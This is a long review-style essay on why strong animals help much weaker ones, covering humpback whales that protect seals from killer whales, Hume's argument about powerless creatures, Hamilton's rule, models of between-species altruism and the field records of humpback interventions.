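# Unrewarded help from the strong to the weak: cross-species rescue and its explanations

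## What counts as unrewarded help across a power gap

In 2009, near the Antarctic Peninsula, a humpback whale lay on its back with a Weddell seal on its chest, out of reach of the killer whales that had been hunting the seal. Biologist Robert Pitman's photograph of the scene appears in Live Science's *Saved by the Whale! Humpbacks Play Hero When Orcas Attack*. Pitman recalls on the website UW360 that when water running off the whale's belly almost washed the seal into the sea, the whale pushed it back into place with a flipper, and that the seal soon swam to a nearby ice floe.

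Researchers in several fields study cases like this, in which a strong animal or person helps a much weaker one that can do nothing in return. Biologists collect reports of them and argue over how natural selection could have allowed them. Moral philosophers have asked since at least the eighteenth century what the strong owe to those who cannot retaliate. More recently, people who work on artificial intelligence have taken up the subject, because humans might one day be the weaker party.

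Such help is puzzling because the usual reasons for helping seem not to apply. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a guide to the field's vocabulary, sorts evolutionary explanations of cooperation into two classes. Helping may benefit the helper, either because both parties have a stake in the outcome or because cooperation is enforced through repayment by the recipient, rewards from onlookers or punishment of those who don't help. Or it may benefit copies of the helper's genes in other individuals, usually relatives.

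A power gap is a difference in strength or ability so large that the weaker party cannot force, punish or usefully repay the stronger. This definition rules out repayment and punishment as explanations for help. The seal could not have hurt the whale for letting it slide off, and it had nothing a whale could use. Reputation is still a possible explanation, but a weaker one, because the seal cannot tell anyone what happened, though other whales might be watching (and among people somebody often is). Kinship can explain help however large the gap. Parents' help for a powerless newborn, for example, poses no evolutionary puzzle. But a whale and a seal are too distantly related for kinship to explain the rescue.

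A power gap exists only when the weaker animal cannot repay the stronger one, so a difference in size is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes Robert Trivers's example of the small "cleaner" fish that swim into the mouths of large reef fish and eat the parasites. If a predator attacks while a cleaner is inside, the large fish waits for it to get out before fleeing, although it could swallow the cleaner and leave at once. An observer who saw only that moment would conclude that a strong animal had risked injury for a weak one. But the large fish returns to the same cleaner many times, and it benefits more from years of cleaning than from one small meal. The cleaner can repay the help, so there is no power gap. Most reports of rescue in the wild describe a single encounter, so we can't tell from them whether the helper was repaid before or afterward.

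### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume used an imaginary power gap, among other cases, to argue that justice owes its existence to its usefulness. He varied the circumstances of human life and asked when the rules of property would lose their point. He thought that people with an endless supply of everything would never have invented such rules, and neither would people who cared as much about every stranger's interest as about their own. He did not blame people for dropping the rules in a shipwreck or a famine.

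Hume imagines a species that lives among us and can reason, but is so much weaker than we are in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but the rules of justice would not apply. They could hold no rights or property against us and would keep only what we let them keep, so only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them. This follows from his general account, in which rules of justice are justified because they prevent the trouble that people can make for one another, since these creatures can make none.

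Hume thought the case was at least partly real. "This is plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals", he writes, before adding two human examples that fit less well. Europeans had been tempted by their superiority over American Indians to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, although in Hume's view women could usually break up the men's alliance through charm and social skill.

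Hume gives the colonial example only one sentence, but it deserves more attention. By his own description, the colonisers partly imagined the gap in power, and once they believed in it, they abandoned kindness as well as justice. That is awkward for a theory in which the weak can rely only on kindness.

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, examines this weakness. On her reading, Hume makes rough equality of power a condition of justice, alongside moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, so the powerless can suffer inhumanity but never injustice. Humanity, in Hume's sense, is a disinterested preference for the well-being of others. It is prompted by sympathy, the mechanism by which one creature's feelings pass to another, and the other party need not give anything back or even know that we exist. In principle, then, humanity could motivate help across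 a power gap. But Zagorac finds that it "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can pity any suffering creature, yet they do most of their good deeds for family and friends. Hume himself thought us naturally very limited in kindness, and on Zagorac's reading his theory gives no grounds for calling someone vicious who does nothing for those outside their circle. She concludes that humanity alone does not protect the vulnerable well enough.

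Hume was writing about what the strong would owe the weak. His argument cannot show how often the strong are kind, but it does narrow the possible causes of their help. If the weak have no bargaining power, any help they get comes from something the helper feels, a habit it carries over from other situations, or a benefit to it that the observer has missed.

### Altruism as an effect and as a motive

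"Altruism" has two meanings, and a good deal of argument about whales and seals comes from confusing them. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises the recipient's, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is acting out of a desire to help another for the other's own sake, regardless of how it affects reproduction.

A mother who sits up all night with a sick child, wanting the child to get well and nothing for herself, is acting altruistically in the psychological sense. Her act is not biologically altruistic, because biologists measure her reproductive success by her surviving children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, adds that selection may well have favoured parents who really care over parents who only pretend to, since those who care will do the job better. An evolutionary explanation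 of a kind motive therefore does not show that the motive is fake. An act can also be biologically altruistic without being psychologically altruistic. A sterile worker ant gives up all reproduction of her own to raise the queen's brood, which is about as altruistic as biology allows, but she presumably has no wishes in the matter.

Both kinds of altruism are hard to establish for a rescue in the wild. Whales cannot report their motives, and West and colleagues count reproductive gains and losses over the actor's whole lifetime. According to the encyclopedia, lifetime fitness is notoriously difficult to estimate.

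Natural selection works on dispositions, over all the occasions when they come into play. Pitman told Live Science that a rule as simple as "interfere with attacking killer whales" might save a related calf and at times help other species. If that is right, the hour spent on a seal brings the rescuing whale nothing, but the rule it followed may benefit it greatly over a lifetime. The rescue then counts as biological altruism if judged on its own, but not if judged as part of the rule.

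Counting over a lifetime also affects whether returned favours qualify as altruism. Direct reciprocity is help that benefits the giver because the recipient is likely to return it. It works only if the two parties meet repeatedly and recognise each other, and if a cheat loses something by cheating. Vampire bats are a standard example, and clear examples in other animals are scarce. A bat dies if it goes without blood for more than a couple of days. Bats that have fed regurgitate some blood for group members that have not, more readily for those that have recently shared with them. Over its life a sharing bat may well gain more than it gives up, in which case its sharing is not biological altruism by the lifetime measure, even though the mechanism is usually called "reciprocal altruism".

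Indirect reciprocity is help that benefits the helper because onlookers treat the helper better afterwards. It requires witnesses, but the recipient doesn't have to do anything in return, which makes it the form of self-interest most likely to work across a power gap.

West and colleagues urge biologists to separate "ultimate" explanations, which concern the survival value of a behaviour and so why it evolved, from "proximate" ones, which concern the mechanism and so what triggers it now. For example, birds evolved to feed the chicks in their nests because those chicks are nearly always their own. But the presence of a chick in the nest triggers the feeding, whether or not the chick is related to the bird, so a small bird will also feed a cuckoo chick.

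So an animal can help another species without having evolved to do so, provided that its helping behavior is triggered in more situations than those that made the behavior useful. This matters because evolution does not seem to favor help between species directly. Kin selection, the process by which a gene for helping spreads through relatives who carry copies of it (Hamilton's rule gives the exact condition), cannot work between species, and according to the encyclopedia, virtually all genuine biological altruism occurs within a species. The comparison with cuckoos is limited, because seals do not live by tricking whales the way cuckoos live by exploiting their hosts' instincts.

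### When help is rescue

Plenty of help is not rescue. A standard set of criteria comes from Nowbahari and Hollis, who study ants and who proposed in 2010 that a behaviour must meet four conditions to count:

- The victim is in distress, in the sense that it will come to serious physical harm unless it gets free or something frees it.
- The rescuer puts itself at risk by making the attempt.
- What the rescuer does suits the victim's predicament, whether or not it succeeds.
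- The act is not rewarding in itself.

The definition leaves out intention so that it can cover both ants and people. An ant that bites at the thread holding a nestmate qualifies, whether or not she understands what the thread is doing. The victim need not call for help. A parent that brings food to a hungry cub is not rescuing it, because ordinary hunger does not count as distress here. A human rescuer who later receives a medal still qualifies, because the medal is not part of the act.

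Under the condition about reward, benefits that come through kin selection or reciprocity do not count as rewards. An ant that frees her sister from a snare has therefore performed a rescue, even though she benefits through kin selection. Rescue by these criteria is a wider category than unrewarded help. Nowbahari and Hollis expected to find rescue only among close relatives or among animals whose lives depend on close cooperation, so a whale with a seal on its chest falls outside what they expected.

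The whale also fits badly with the condition about risk. *Humpback whales interfering when mammal-eating killer whales attack other species* (Pitman, Deecke and colleagues, 2016), which lists the seal among the animals that "probably" escaped, judges that healthy adult humpbacks are close to immune from killer whales and mainly spend time and energy on these encounters. More generally, the strength that allows an animal to help a much weaker one will often protect it from the danger as well, and a person who lifts a hedgehog out of a drain risks almost nothing. Much of the help given across a power gap would therefore not count as rescue if risk were required. It would count if the helper only had to give up something real, such as time or effort, though so would some small kindnesses. This looser condition seems better for studying why the strong help the weak, as long as someone can identify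 what the helper gave up.

Stenstrom, Deimeke and colleagues (2026), in *What is Rescue Anyways?*, also found risk hard to assess. Their review covers rescue across the animal kingdom and uses a modified version of the 2010 criteria. They describe rescue as aid to an individual in distress or danger with "no obvious direct benefit" to the helper. This wording is more cautious than "not rewarding" because a benefit may still appear later. They also sort cases into three groups instead of judging each one as rescue or not, which allows for behaviour that resembles rescue but doesn't quite qualify.

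Stenstrom and colleagues think rescue may be more common than biologists had supposed. They believe many relevant behaviours are missing from the literature on rescue because the researchers who study them use other words. A search for "rescue" could easily miss a whale paper about "mobbing", the biologists' term for prey ganging up on a predator.

The review also tallies the drivers that researchers have proposed for such behaviour. The tally should be read with care, because the explanation a researcher proposes may depend on the animal. Nowbahari and Hollis, who study ants, base their predictions about rescue largely on kin selection. This is understandable because ants in a colony are usually close relatives and few biologists want to attribute empathy to an ant. A researcher studying a mammal that is visibly upset by a companion's distress might well think of empathy first.

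Kin selection and empathy probably do not compete, though, because kin selection is an ultimate explanation and empathy a proximate one. A rat might free a trapped companion because the companion's distress upsets it, and rats might have evolved to be upset by distress because the animals near them were mostly relatives. Both explanations would then be true. How often researchers propose each one depends on which question they chose to answer, so it is little evidence of which explanation is right.

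### The rival explanations

Kin selection cannot directly explain why the strong help weaker members of another species, and direct reciprocity cannot explain help that is never returned. Five explanations remain, some of them closely related, and different evidence would count against each.

- Spillover is a response that evolved to benefit kin, young or group members and that outsiders also trigger; Pitman and colleagues take the word from Norris and Dohl, who used it in 1980. Animals that rescued outsiders but never defended or tended their own kind would count against it.
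- The caregiving instinct, the most specific version of spillover, is an evolved readiness to protect and tend the young, set off by cues such as helplessness and distress calls. It would lose support if helpers took no more notice of small, helpless or crying victims than of large, silent ones.
- Empathy means being affected by another's state in a way that fits that state, and its simplest relative is emotional contagion, in which one animal takes on another's emotional state just by perceiving it. Help that went on unchanged when the helper could not perceive the victim's distress would count against both.
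- The by-product of cognition hypothesis holds that concern for the weak arises from general intelligence, without anything having selected or trained for it. Highly intelligent species that ignore the weak would be evidence against it, as would dim ones that help them.
- Hidden self-interest covers any return to the helper that observers have overlooked, such as a better reputation or a predator driven out of the area. Costly help to a stranger, with no witnesses and no later advantage to the helper, would tell against it.

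Some of these are harder to test than they look. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, 2026) proposes describing empathy as a profile with several dimensions, on which species can differ in some respects and agree in others. An experiment that rules out one dimension may therefore leave the others open. For example, Pitman and colleagues infer that humpbacks come in response to the calls of the attacking killer whales, probably without knowing what the prey is. This is evidence against empathy as the reason they set out, but it is much weaker evidence about why a whale stays once it has arrived and can see a seal.

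Hidden self-interest has the opposite weakness as an explanation, because it is almost too easy to defend. *Tending the sick*, a 2025 paper on humpbacks that stay with entangled companions, lists several benefits that a helper might gain from an unrelated whale: a stronger social bond, a partner in cooperative feeding, protection in a group, or a better chance of mating later on. All are possible, and the paper suggests tracking the whales later in life to see whether any of these benefits occur. Until someone does, the explanation can fit nearly any observation, because a defender can always suggest another benefit that nobody has measured. It becomes testable only when the defender commits to a specific benefit. A humpback has far fewer possible benefits to gain from helping a seal than from helping another humpback.

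None of the competing explanations has been generally accepted, even for humpback whales, the best-known case. *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, a 2025 review, still calls the humpbacks' motives puzzling and mentions two possibilities: the whales may have a culture of harassing predators that they learn from one another, or they may have a general protective response to signs of distress.

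Several of the explanations can be true together, as kin selection and empathy can in the rat. The behaviour may have originated in a caregiving instinct and may work through empathy from moment to moment. The explanations conflict over whether concern for the weak originated as spillover from the care of kin and young or as a by-product of intelligence. An intelligent creature with no history of such care should feel this concern if it comes with intelligence, but has no particular reason to if it is spillover.

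## When natural selection can favour helping another species

Biologists who ask whether selection can favour helping keep count of copies of genes. Suppose that a gene makes its carriers help a neighbour, and that one act of help costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the recipient *b* extra offspring. The gene loses copies through the helper in proportion to *c*. It gains copies through the recipient only if the recipient carries it too, and if *r* measures how much likelier than chance that is, the gain is proportional to *rb*. The gene spreads when

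*rb* > *c*

*Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) traces this rule to W. D. Hamilton, who proposed it in 1964. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2 and first cousins an *r* of 1/8, so selection favours help that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring only if it gives a sibling more than two extra offspring, or a cousin more than eight.

*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines *r* as the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is one. This is different from the share of DNA two animals have in common. Any two humpbacks share almost all their DNA, yet *r* between two whales drawn at random is zero, because helping a random whale does not make the gene for helping more common relative to the alternative version. By this definition, *r* could in principle be above zero between strangers, or even between members of different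 species.

The condition for direct reciprocity looks much the same. If a helper pays *c* now and receives *b* later with probability *w*, it comes out ahead when

*wb* > *c*

A longer game gives the same answer. Suppose two partners each help in every round for as long as the other does, and *w* is the chance that another round follows. They play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so each can expect to earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A cheat gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping earns more than cheating when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which rearranges to *wb* > *c*.

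In Hamilton's rule, *b* is what the recipient gains, but in the second condition it is what the helper gets back. These amounts are very different when the helper is much more powerful than the recipient. A seal may gain its life, but it would have nothing of value to return even if it met the same whale every day. For a whale and a seal that never meet again, *r* and *w* are both zero, so both conditions become 0 > *c*, which is false for any cost, however large the benefit to the seal.

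Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, describes the dispute over Hamilton's rule that began in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the theory in *Nature* and 137 biologists signed one of the replies. Part of the dispute is about whether the rule explains anything. According to Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, its most general form covers every case of natural selection, including those where *r* is zero and those where *r* is positive for reasons other than kinship, and may therefore reveal little about causes. Simpler versions assume, among other things, that selection is weak and that benefits add up neatly. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* tested the original version on evolving robots whose genes broke several of the usual assumptions, and the rule still correctly predicted when altruism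 would evolve. Whichever version one prefers, a gene that reduces its carriers' number of offspring and benefits no carrier in return will decline, so anyone who thinks selection can favour help between species has to identify some such benefit.

### Helpers that end up as neighbours

Darwin thought natural selection could not produce a trait that served only another species. He wrote that proof that a structure in one species had formed for the exclusive good of another "would annihilate my theory".

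Steven Frank modelled individuals of one species that give a level of help *x* and partners in another species that give a level of help *y*, as he explains in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013). The helper gains nothing from the partner's genes, because a member of another species cannot carry the variants that decide how the helper's own species evolves. But the helper can benefit from an association between *x* and *y*. If helpful individuals tend to have helpful partners, the help they receive makes up for some of what they lose by helping, and the strength of that association takes the place of *r*. Frank suggested that selection itself could create such an association where offspring settle close to their parents, but his model did not follow the process through time, so it was unclear how robust the result was.

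Wyatt, West and Gardner (2013), in *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?*, built a model to find out. They imagined an endless row of patches, each holding one individual of species A and one of species B. Every individual either helps its patch mate or doesn't, depending on a single gene, and helpers help whoever is there. An individual's fecundity, meaning the number of offspring it can put into competition, starts from 1 and depends on both genes in the patch:

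| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual helps** | 1 + *b* − *c* | 1 − *c* |
| **Individual does not help** | 1 + *b* | 1 |

Every individual dies each generation, and nearly all leave a clone in the same patch. When one dies without leaving a clone, the two nearest members of its species compete for the empty place, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its fecundity.

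If a few helpers of each species appear at random in a population of non-helpers, most of their lines die out, because a helper beside a non-helper loses *c* and gains nothing. Occasionally, though, a helper of species A shares a patch with a helper of species B. If *b* exceeds *c*, each then produces more offspring than the non-helpers around it, and their offspring may take over the next patch in both species. This creates a growing chain of patches with two helpers in each.

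The chain is vulnerable at its edge because the two species do not always advance together. When a helper of species A settles one patch beyond the last helper of species B, it gives help but receives none, while the non-helper beside it benefits without helping. The chain grows on average only if *b* > 2 + √(8 − 4*c* + *c*²), which is about 4.8 when the cost *c* is close to zero and 4.2 when it is close to 1.

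Mutation increases the benefit that help must provide for selection to favour it. A non-helper that arises in the middle of a chain receives its partner's help without helping in return, so its descendants spread along the chain from inside. Helpers then have to gain ground at the edge faster than they lose it in the middle. *Coevolutionary Adaptation in Mutualisms* (Wyatt, 2014), the thesis that includes this work as a chapter, puts the required benefit at roughly 7.1 for a cost near zero and 6.4 for a cost near 1. Simulations of finite populations agree. Help therefore has to raise the partner's fecundity to seven or eight times its normal level, a very large effect for one animal to have on another.

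Surprisingly, helping evolves slightly more easily when it reduces the helper's fitness more, because selection then acts more strongly to remove lone helpers, leaving the paired ones. Biologists already knew that limited movement can favour indiscriminate help within a species, because neighbours tend to be kin. Here, limited movement and selection together produce something like relatedness between species.

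Whether this counts as altruism between species depends on which species' genes are included in the analysis. Wyatt and colleagues separate the costs and benefits in Hamilton's rule by regressing an individual's fitness on the genes that influence it. If the regression includes only genes from the individual's own species, the help the individual gets from its partner is attributed to earlier helpers of its own species, because without them selection would have eliminated helpers in the other species. A helper then bears a cost to keep good partners nearby for its relatives' descendants, and the behaviour is altruism *within* a species, with the other species as a tool. If the regression includes genes from both species, the partner counts as a kind of relative because it shares the disposition to help, and the behaviour is altruism *between* species.

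Wyatt and colleagues say their mathematics cannot settle which accounting is better, but they give a reason to lean towards the first. Members of a species who share ancestors are related across the whole genome, so selection can build complicated adaptations for their common benefit, whereas the association between species may exist only at the genes for helping. Wyatt and colleagues side with Darwin on the narrower ground that the first accounting is always available and leaves nothing out, so a benefit to another species is never the *only* explanation of a trait that selection has built.

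That seems right, but the model's assumptions matter more for help across a power gap. The recipient species must also produce helpers, and their help must be very valuable. Offspring must also settle nearby, because according to Wyatt, helpers of two species could not stay together if all young animals dispersed at random. A humpback that saves a seal in the Antarctic gets no help from seals in return, and neither do its calves. Although the model shows that help between species can evolve without any animal tracking favours, it doesn't show that strong animals could evolve to help those that can't help in return.

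### Benefits that come back through the ecosystem

A recipient might be useful to its helper without doing anything for it on purpose. Hare, Blossey and Reeve (2018), in *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics*, start from this thought. Their model asks when it pays an individual to change the success of another species by an amount *x* at a cost *c*. Let *z* be the individual's baseline fitness, *a* the recipient's existing success, and *r* the amount by which each unit of the recipient's success changes the individual's fitness. Acting pays if

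*z* + *r*(*a* + *x*) − *c* > *z* + *ra*

and cancelling the terms common to both sides leaves *rx* > *c*. The form is Hamilton's, but this *r*, which Hare and colleagues call "ecological relatedness", has nothing to do with genes. It is positive for a crop and negative for a pathogen, and it can vary from place to place.

Helping one species can also change the success of others. The model multiplies each of these changes by the affected species' own value to the helper, then adds the results to the direct value of the species being helped to get its net value, *r*′. Suppose that for each extra large carnivore, a village loses 2 units through lost livestock but gains 5 through the carnivore's effects on other animals. The carnivore's direct value is −2 and its net value is +3, so people who protected it would do better than people who shot it. Hare and colleagues suggest that awe of dangerous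 animals, or the belief that they have value in themselves, may have evolved partly because benefits of this kind are so hard to see.

They also let effort vary continuously. If costs rise faster than benefits as effort increases, there is a best level of effort, which can be quite sensitive to *r*′. With their illustrative values, increasing *r*′ from 1.4 to 1.8 raises the best effort from about 1.3 to 3.0.

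Hare and colleagues state that selection would not favour such help without return benefits, so the help their model explains is a kind of investment. The model also predicts that where *r*′ is negative, selection favours spending effort to make the other species worse off. They call this persecution and give the extirpation of the anthrax bacterium as an extreme case.

One seal more or less can hardly change a humpback's food supply, so *x* is tiny and *rx* is too small to make up for even an hour's effort. But killer whales hunt humpback calves, so their ecological relatedness to a humpback is presumably negative. Spoiling their hunt might therefore benefit the humpback, even though the seal's survival does not. On this application of the model, which its creators don't discuss, the behaviour would be persecution of killer whales, and seals would benefit only by accident.

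Hare and colleagues acknowledge that free-riding limits their model. If harassment makes a bay safer for calves, every humpback in the bay benefits, including those that went on feeding and left the work to others. Selection can therefore favour helping only if the benefit falls mainly on the helper or its kin. There is also an objection to what the model could mean for ethics. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whose position Woodford summarises, argues against approaches of this sort because he thinks evolutionary theory has limited power to evaluate or justify altruistic values. His view is compatible with accepting the inequality.

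### The price of answering every attack

Spillover finds its return on other occasions. Take a whale that follows the rule "respond to every attack". It pays *c* each time. In a share *p* of the attacks the victim is another humpback, which gains *B* from the help and has an average relatedness *r* to the helper. In the rest the victim is a seal, a sea lion or something else, and nothing comes back. Averaged over all attacks, selection favours the rule when

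*prB* > *c*

In published field records of humpbacks at killer whale attacks, about 11% of the identified victims were humpbacks. With *p* = 0.11, and *r* = 0.1 as an illustration, *pr* is 0.011 and *B* must exceed about 91*c*. The threshold moves a good deal with both numbers:

| Share of victims that are humpbacks | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400*c* | 200*c* | 80*c* |
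| 0.11 | 182*c* | 91*c* | 36*c* |
| 0.30 | 67*c* | 33*c* | 13*c* |

A ratio of 91 does not look absurd if answering an attack takes a whale little time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a female humpback spends 3,000 hours feeding for every calf she rears, and that answering an attack takes up one of those hours. Then *c* is 1/3,000 of a calf and 91*c* is about 0.03 of a calf, so her arrival would have to raise a humpback calf's chance of survival by only three percentage points. Injuries or much longer encounters would increase that figure.

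The weakest of these numbers is probably *r*. A value of 0.1 is not far below that of first cousins, which is high for whales that are merely within earshot. Some evidence does suggest a value above zero. *Mother Knows Best*, a study of 68 recognisable humpbacks off western South Africa over 18 years, found evidence that whales return to feeding grounds they learned from their mothers, so relatives may well gather in the same waters. But it also found that most associations between whales there were short.

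The value of *p* comes from encounters that people saw humpbacks attend, but the rule applies to every attack a whale hears. If whales are more likely to ignore attacks on seals than attacks on humpbacks, humpbacks are the victims in less than 11% of the attacks heard, and a rule of answering all of them would need a larger *B*. In Mongabay's *humpback whales rescue seals and other animals from killer whales* (2016), Robert Pitman says nearly all whales are still recovering from twentieth-century whaling. When humpbacks were more numerous, their calves may have made up a larger share of the victims, in which case today's *p* would be lower than when the behaviour evolved.

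Even if the rule pays, a more selective one might pay better. Consider a whale that first identifies the victim, at a cost *k*, and helps only humpbacks. On average it spends *k* + *pc* per attack where the indiscriminate whale spends *c*, and both get the same return. The selective whale does worse only if

*k* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* = 0.11, indiscriminate helping does as well as selective helping only if identifying the victim reduces the helper's fitness by at least 89% as much as helping does. If identification doesn't reduce fitness at all, selective helping is always favoured. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* similarly finds that, within a species, helping only those who carry a matching tag is favoured over helping everyone whenever the tags vary.

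The best examples of indiscriminate help come from animals for which *p* is high. *The Evolution of Indiscriminate Altruism in a Cooperatively Breeding Mammal* reports that meerkats largely ignore relatedness when they help pups and group mates. Its model shows that this can beat discrimination when most of the group are close kin and animals make mistakes in recognising kin. If nine recipients in ten are kin, (1 − *p*)*c* is only a tenth of *c*, so even a little effort or error makes discrimination not worthwhile. Male poison frogs get a similar result by using territory as a simple cue. Ringler, Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Adopt, ignore, or kill?*, presented males with clutches that were not theirs. The frogs cared for any clutch inside their own territory, but switched to eating the eggs when they took over a new one. For the humpback, *p* is around a tenth, so (1 − *p*)*c* is about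 nine-tenths of *c*, which favours discrimination.

Selection can still favour indiscriminate help if a selective whale wrongly turns away from a fraction *e* of humpback victims. Each such error loses *rB* − *c*, so indiscriminate help is now favoured if *k* + *pe*(*rB* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*. If *B* is 1,000*c*, which in the example above means raising a calf's chance of survival by a third, an error rate of about 8% is enough even when *k* is zero. *Why humans might help strangers* describes the general principle, known as error management: when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, selection favours a strategy that avoids the more harmful kind and makes more of the less harmful kind. For a humpback, helping a seal would be a less harmful mistake than failing to help another humpback.

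This explanation works better for the whale's journey than for what it does on arrival. A humpback that hears killer whales calling may be unable to identify their victim without swimming there. If it can tell a seal from a calf at close range, it could then turn back and avoid more effort and risk. Staying for an hour with a seal in plain view therefore needs further explanation. Perhaps the response, once triggered, continues even when the victim is a seal, or a small animal in trouble triggers a caregiving instinct, or harassing killer whales benefits the humpback whatever they are attacking.

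Long-tailed tits show that a response can be beneficial on average even if it sometimes helps outsiders, although here the outsiders belong to the same species. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used records from a valley in Sheffield that go back to 1994. Predators destroy most nests, and some of the birds that lose theirs go on to feed another pair's chicks. Each helper adds about 0.29 surviving young males to a brood, and its average relatedness to the brood is 0.16. Multiplying these gives an indirect benefit of roughly 0.05. Hatchwell and colleagues found that the benefits to kin outweighed what helpers lost in survival, so helping satisfies Hamilton's rule. Yet a substantial proportion of helpers feed chicks that are not their kin, even though these birds recognise relatives by their calls and prefer to help them. *Variation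 in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* argues that we should expect such errors where caring for chicks takes little from the helper and the possible benefit to kin is high.

### How long a costly spillover can last

If a selective rule would do better, natural selection should eventually replace the indiscriminate one, but this can take a very long time. The pace depends on the selective whale's relative reproductive advantage, *s*. By a standard result in population genetics, a variant with a steady advantage *s* needs about 9.2/*s* generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%.

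Suppose the whale that loses 1/3,000 of a calf per attack meets ten attacks in a life in which it would otherwise rear ten calves. A variant that avoided the wasted 89% of this help without otherwise reducing its reproduction would have an advantage of about 0.0003. It would take some 31,000 generations to replace the original, or about 600,000 years at twenty years per generation. If the wasted help reduced lifetime reproduction by 1% instead, the replacement would take about 900 generations, or 18,000 years. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for real humpbacks, but they show how much the time depends on the reproduction lost by helping. The strong usually lose little by helping the weak, so selection would be slowest to remove this kind of spillover.

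Those times also apply only if the better variant already exists. Under R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Wyatt's thesis discusses, selection raises fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. If every whale inherits the same indiscriminate response, that variance is zero and selection cannot change it. A new mutation for selectivity would probably vanish by chance while still rare. With an advantage of 0.0003, it would have roughly one chance in 1,700 of becoming established.

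A behaviour can likewise persist after a recent change in circumstances means that selection no longer favours it. Industrial whaling in the twentieth century happened only a few whale generations ago, far too recently for whales to have evolved genetically in response to any change in *p*. If whales learn from one another how to treat killer whales, their behaviour could adjust much sooner. Hare and colleagues make the same point about people, whose customs can adapt to a changing environment faster than their genes can.

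So the persistence of a habit that takes effort or carries risk is poor evidence of whether the habit benefits the animal or is a mistake. A rule that wastes effort most of the times it operates can still last indefinitely if every available alternative would do the animal more harm.

### What selection for display would predict

A rescue can improve the helper's reputation, whoever the victim is. Suppose a useful witness sees the rescue with probability *q*, and impressing that witness is worth *A* to the helper through mating, alliances or better treatment. If *c* is the fitness the helper loses by rescuing, selection favours the display when *qA* > *c*, regardless of how much the victim benefits or how closely it is related to the helper.

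If humpbacks confront killer whales to impress other humpbacks, they should do it more when others are near enough to notice, and seldom when alone. Whales with the most to gain from being seen, such as males near females, should do it most. They should favour conspicuous actions over effective ones, and might lose interest in the seal once the confrontation was over. Whales that intervene should also have more success later with potential mates or partners than similar whales that stayed away.

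Spillover predicts that whales will respond to the cues that normally mean a relative or a calf is in danger, whether or not anyone is watching. The response should be strongest when those cues are clearest, and a lone whale should respond much as a whale in company does, unless company makes helping safer. This exception makes the two explanations hard to separate in the field, because a second whale can both see the response and assist with it.

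Helping is also harder to explain as a display when the helper is very strong. A signal of quality convinces onlookers because lower-quality animals cannot manage it. If nearly any healthy adult humpback can face killer whales without much danger, doing so reveals little about how one adult compares with others, except perhaps that it has time to spare.

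## Field records of humpback whales confronting killer whales

Most of the evidence about humpbacks at killer whale attacks comes from one collection of eyewitness accounts. Pitman and colleagues gathered reports of 115 interactions between the two species, which at least 54 observers around the world recorded between 1951 and 2012. Nearly all were chance sightings by people on whale-watching boats or by researchers studying whales for other reasons. Of the 115 interactions, 48 were in Monterey Bay, California, and 27 were in southeast Alaska. The accounts vary widely in accuracy and detail, and Pitman and colleagues published them largely unedited.

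Some populations of killer whales eat mostly fish. Others hunt mammals, and these are the ones that threaten humpbacks, mainly the young. In these records they approached humpbacks 27 times and attacked 23 times, apparently targeting a calf or a juvenile in nearly every case. Twice they approached a lone humpback that observers could identify as an adult, and both times they left within about five minutes.

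Humpbacks approached killer whales 41 times in all. In 38 of these cases the killer whales were mammal-eaters, and at least 32 of those groups were attacking or eating something at the time. The three approaches to known or suspected fish-eaters ended without incident. In one, two humpbacks followed the killer whales for at least two hours.

### Victims, distances and outcomes

In another 43 encounters, nobody knew which species had started the encounter, often because the observer arrived late. If these are included, there were 56 attacks in which observers could tell whether the victim was a humpback. Six (11%) were on humpbacks. The rest were on sea lions (27), seals (7), gray whales (5), ocean sunfish (2), a minke whale, a Dall's porpoise and seven unidentified animals that were not humpbacks.

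The spillover calculation depends heavily on this percentage, which is based on only six cases. The true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%, even if the 56 attacks were a random sample. They are not, because nearly half of all the records come from one bay with a busy whale-watching trade, and some animals appear more than once.

Six observers estimated that humpbacks had travelled between 200 metres and 3.2 kilometres to reach an attack. The longest distance, 7.6 kilometres, is inferred from photographs that show a humpback feeding that far away about six hours before it appeared among killer whales attacking a gray whale calf. Nobody watched it in between, so it may not have set out because of the attack. Two other humpbacks at the same attack had been feeding more than six kilometres away about two and a half hours earlier, which left them less time for detours.

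The encounters lasted from 15 minutes to at least 437. The ten observed from start to finish averaged 59 minutes, but this probably understates the typical length, since observers often left before the long ones ended. No adult humpback suffered a serious wound in any of the accounts, though a few observers saw minor bleeding or bits of skin in the water. The humpbacks mostly lost time they would otherwise have spent feeding, resting or socialising.

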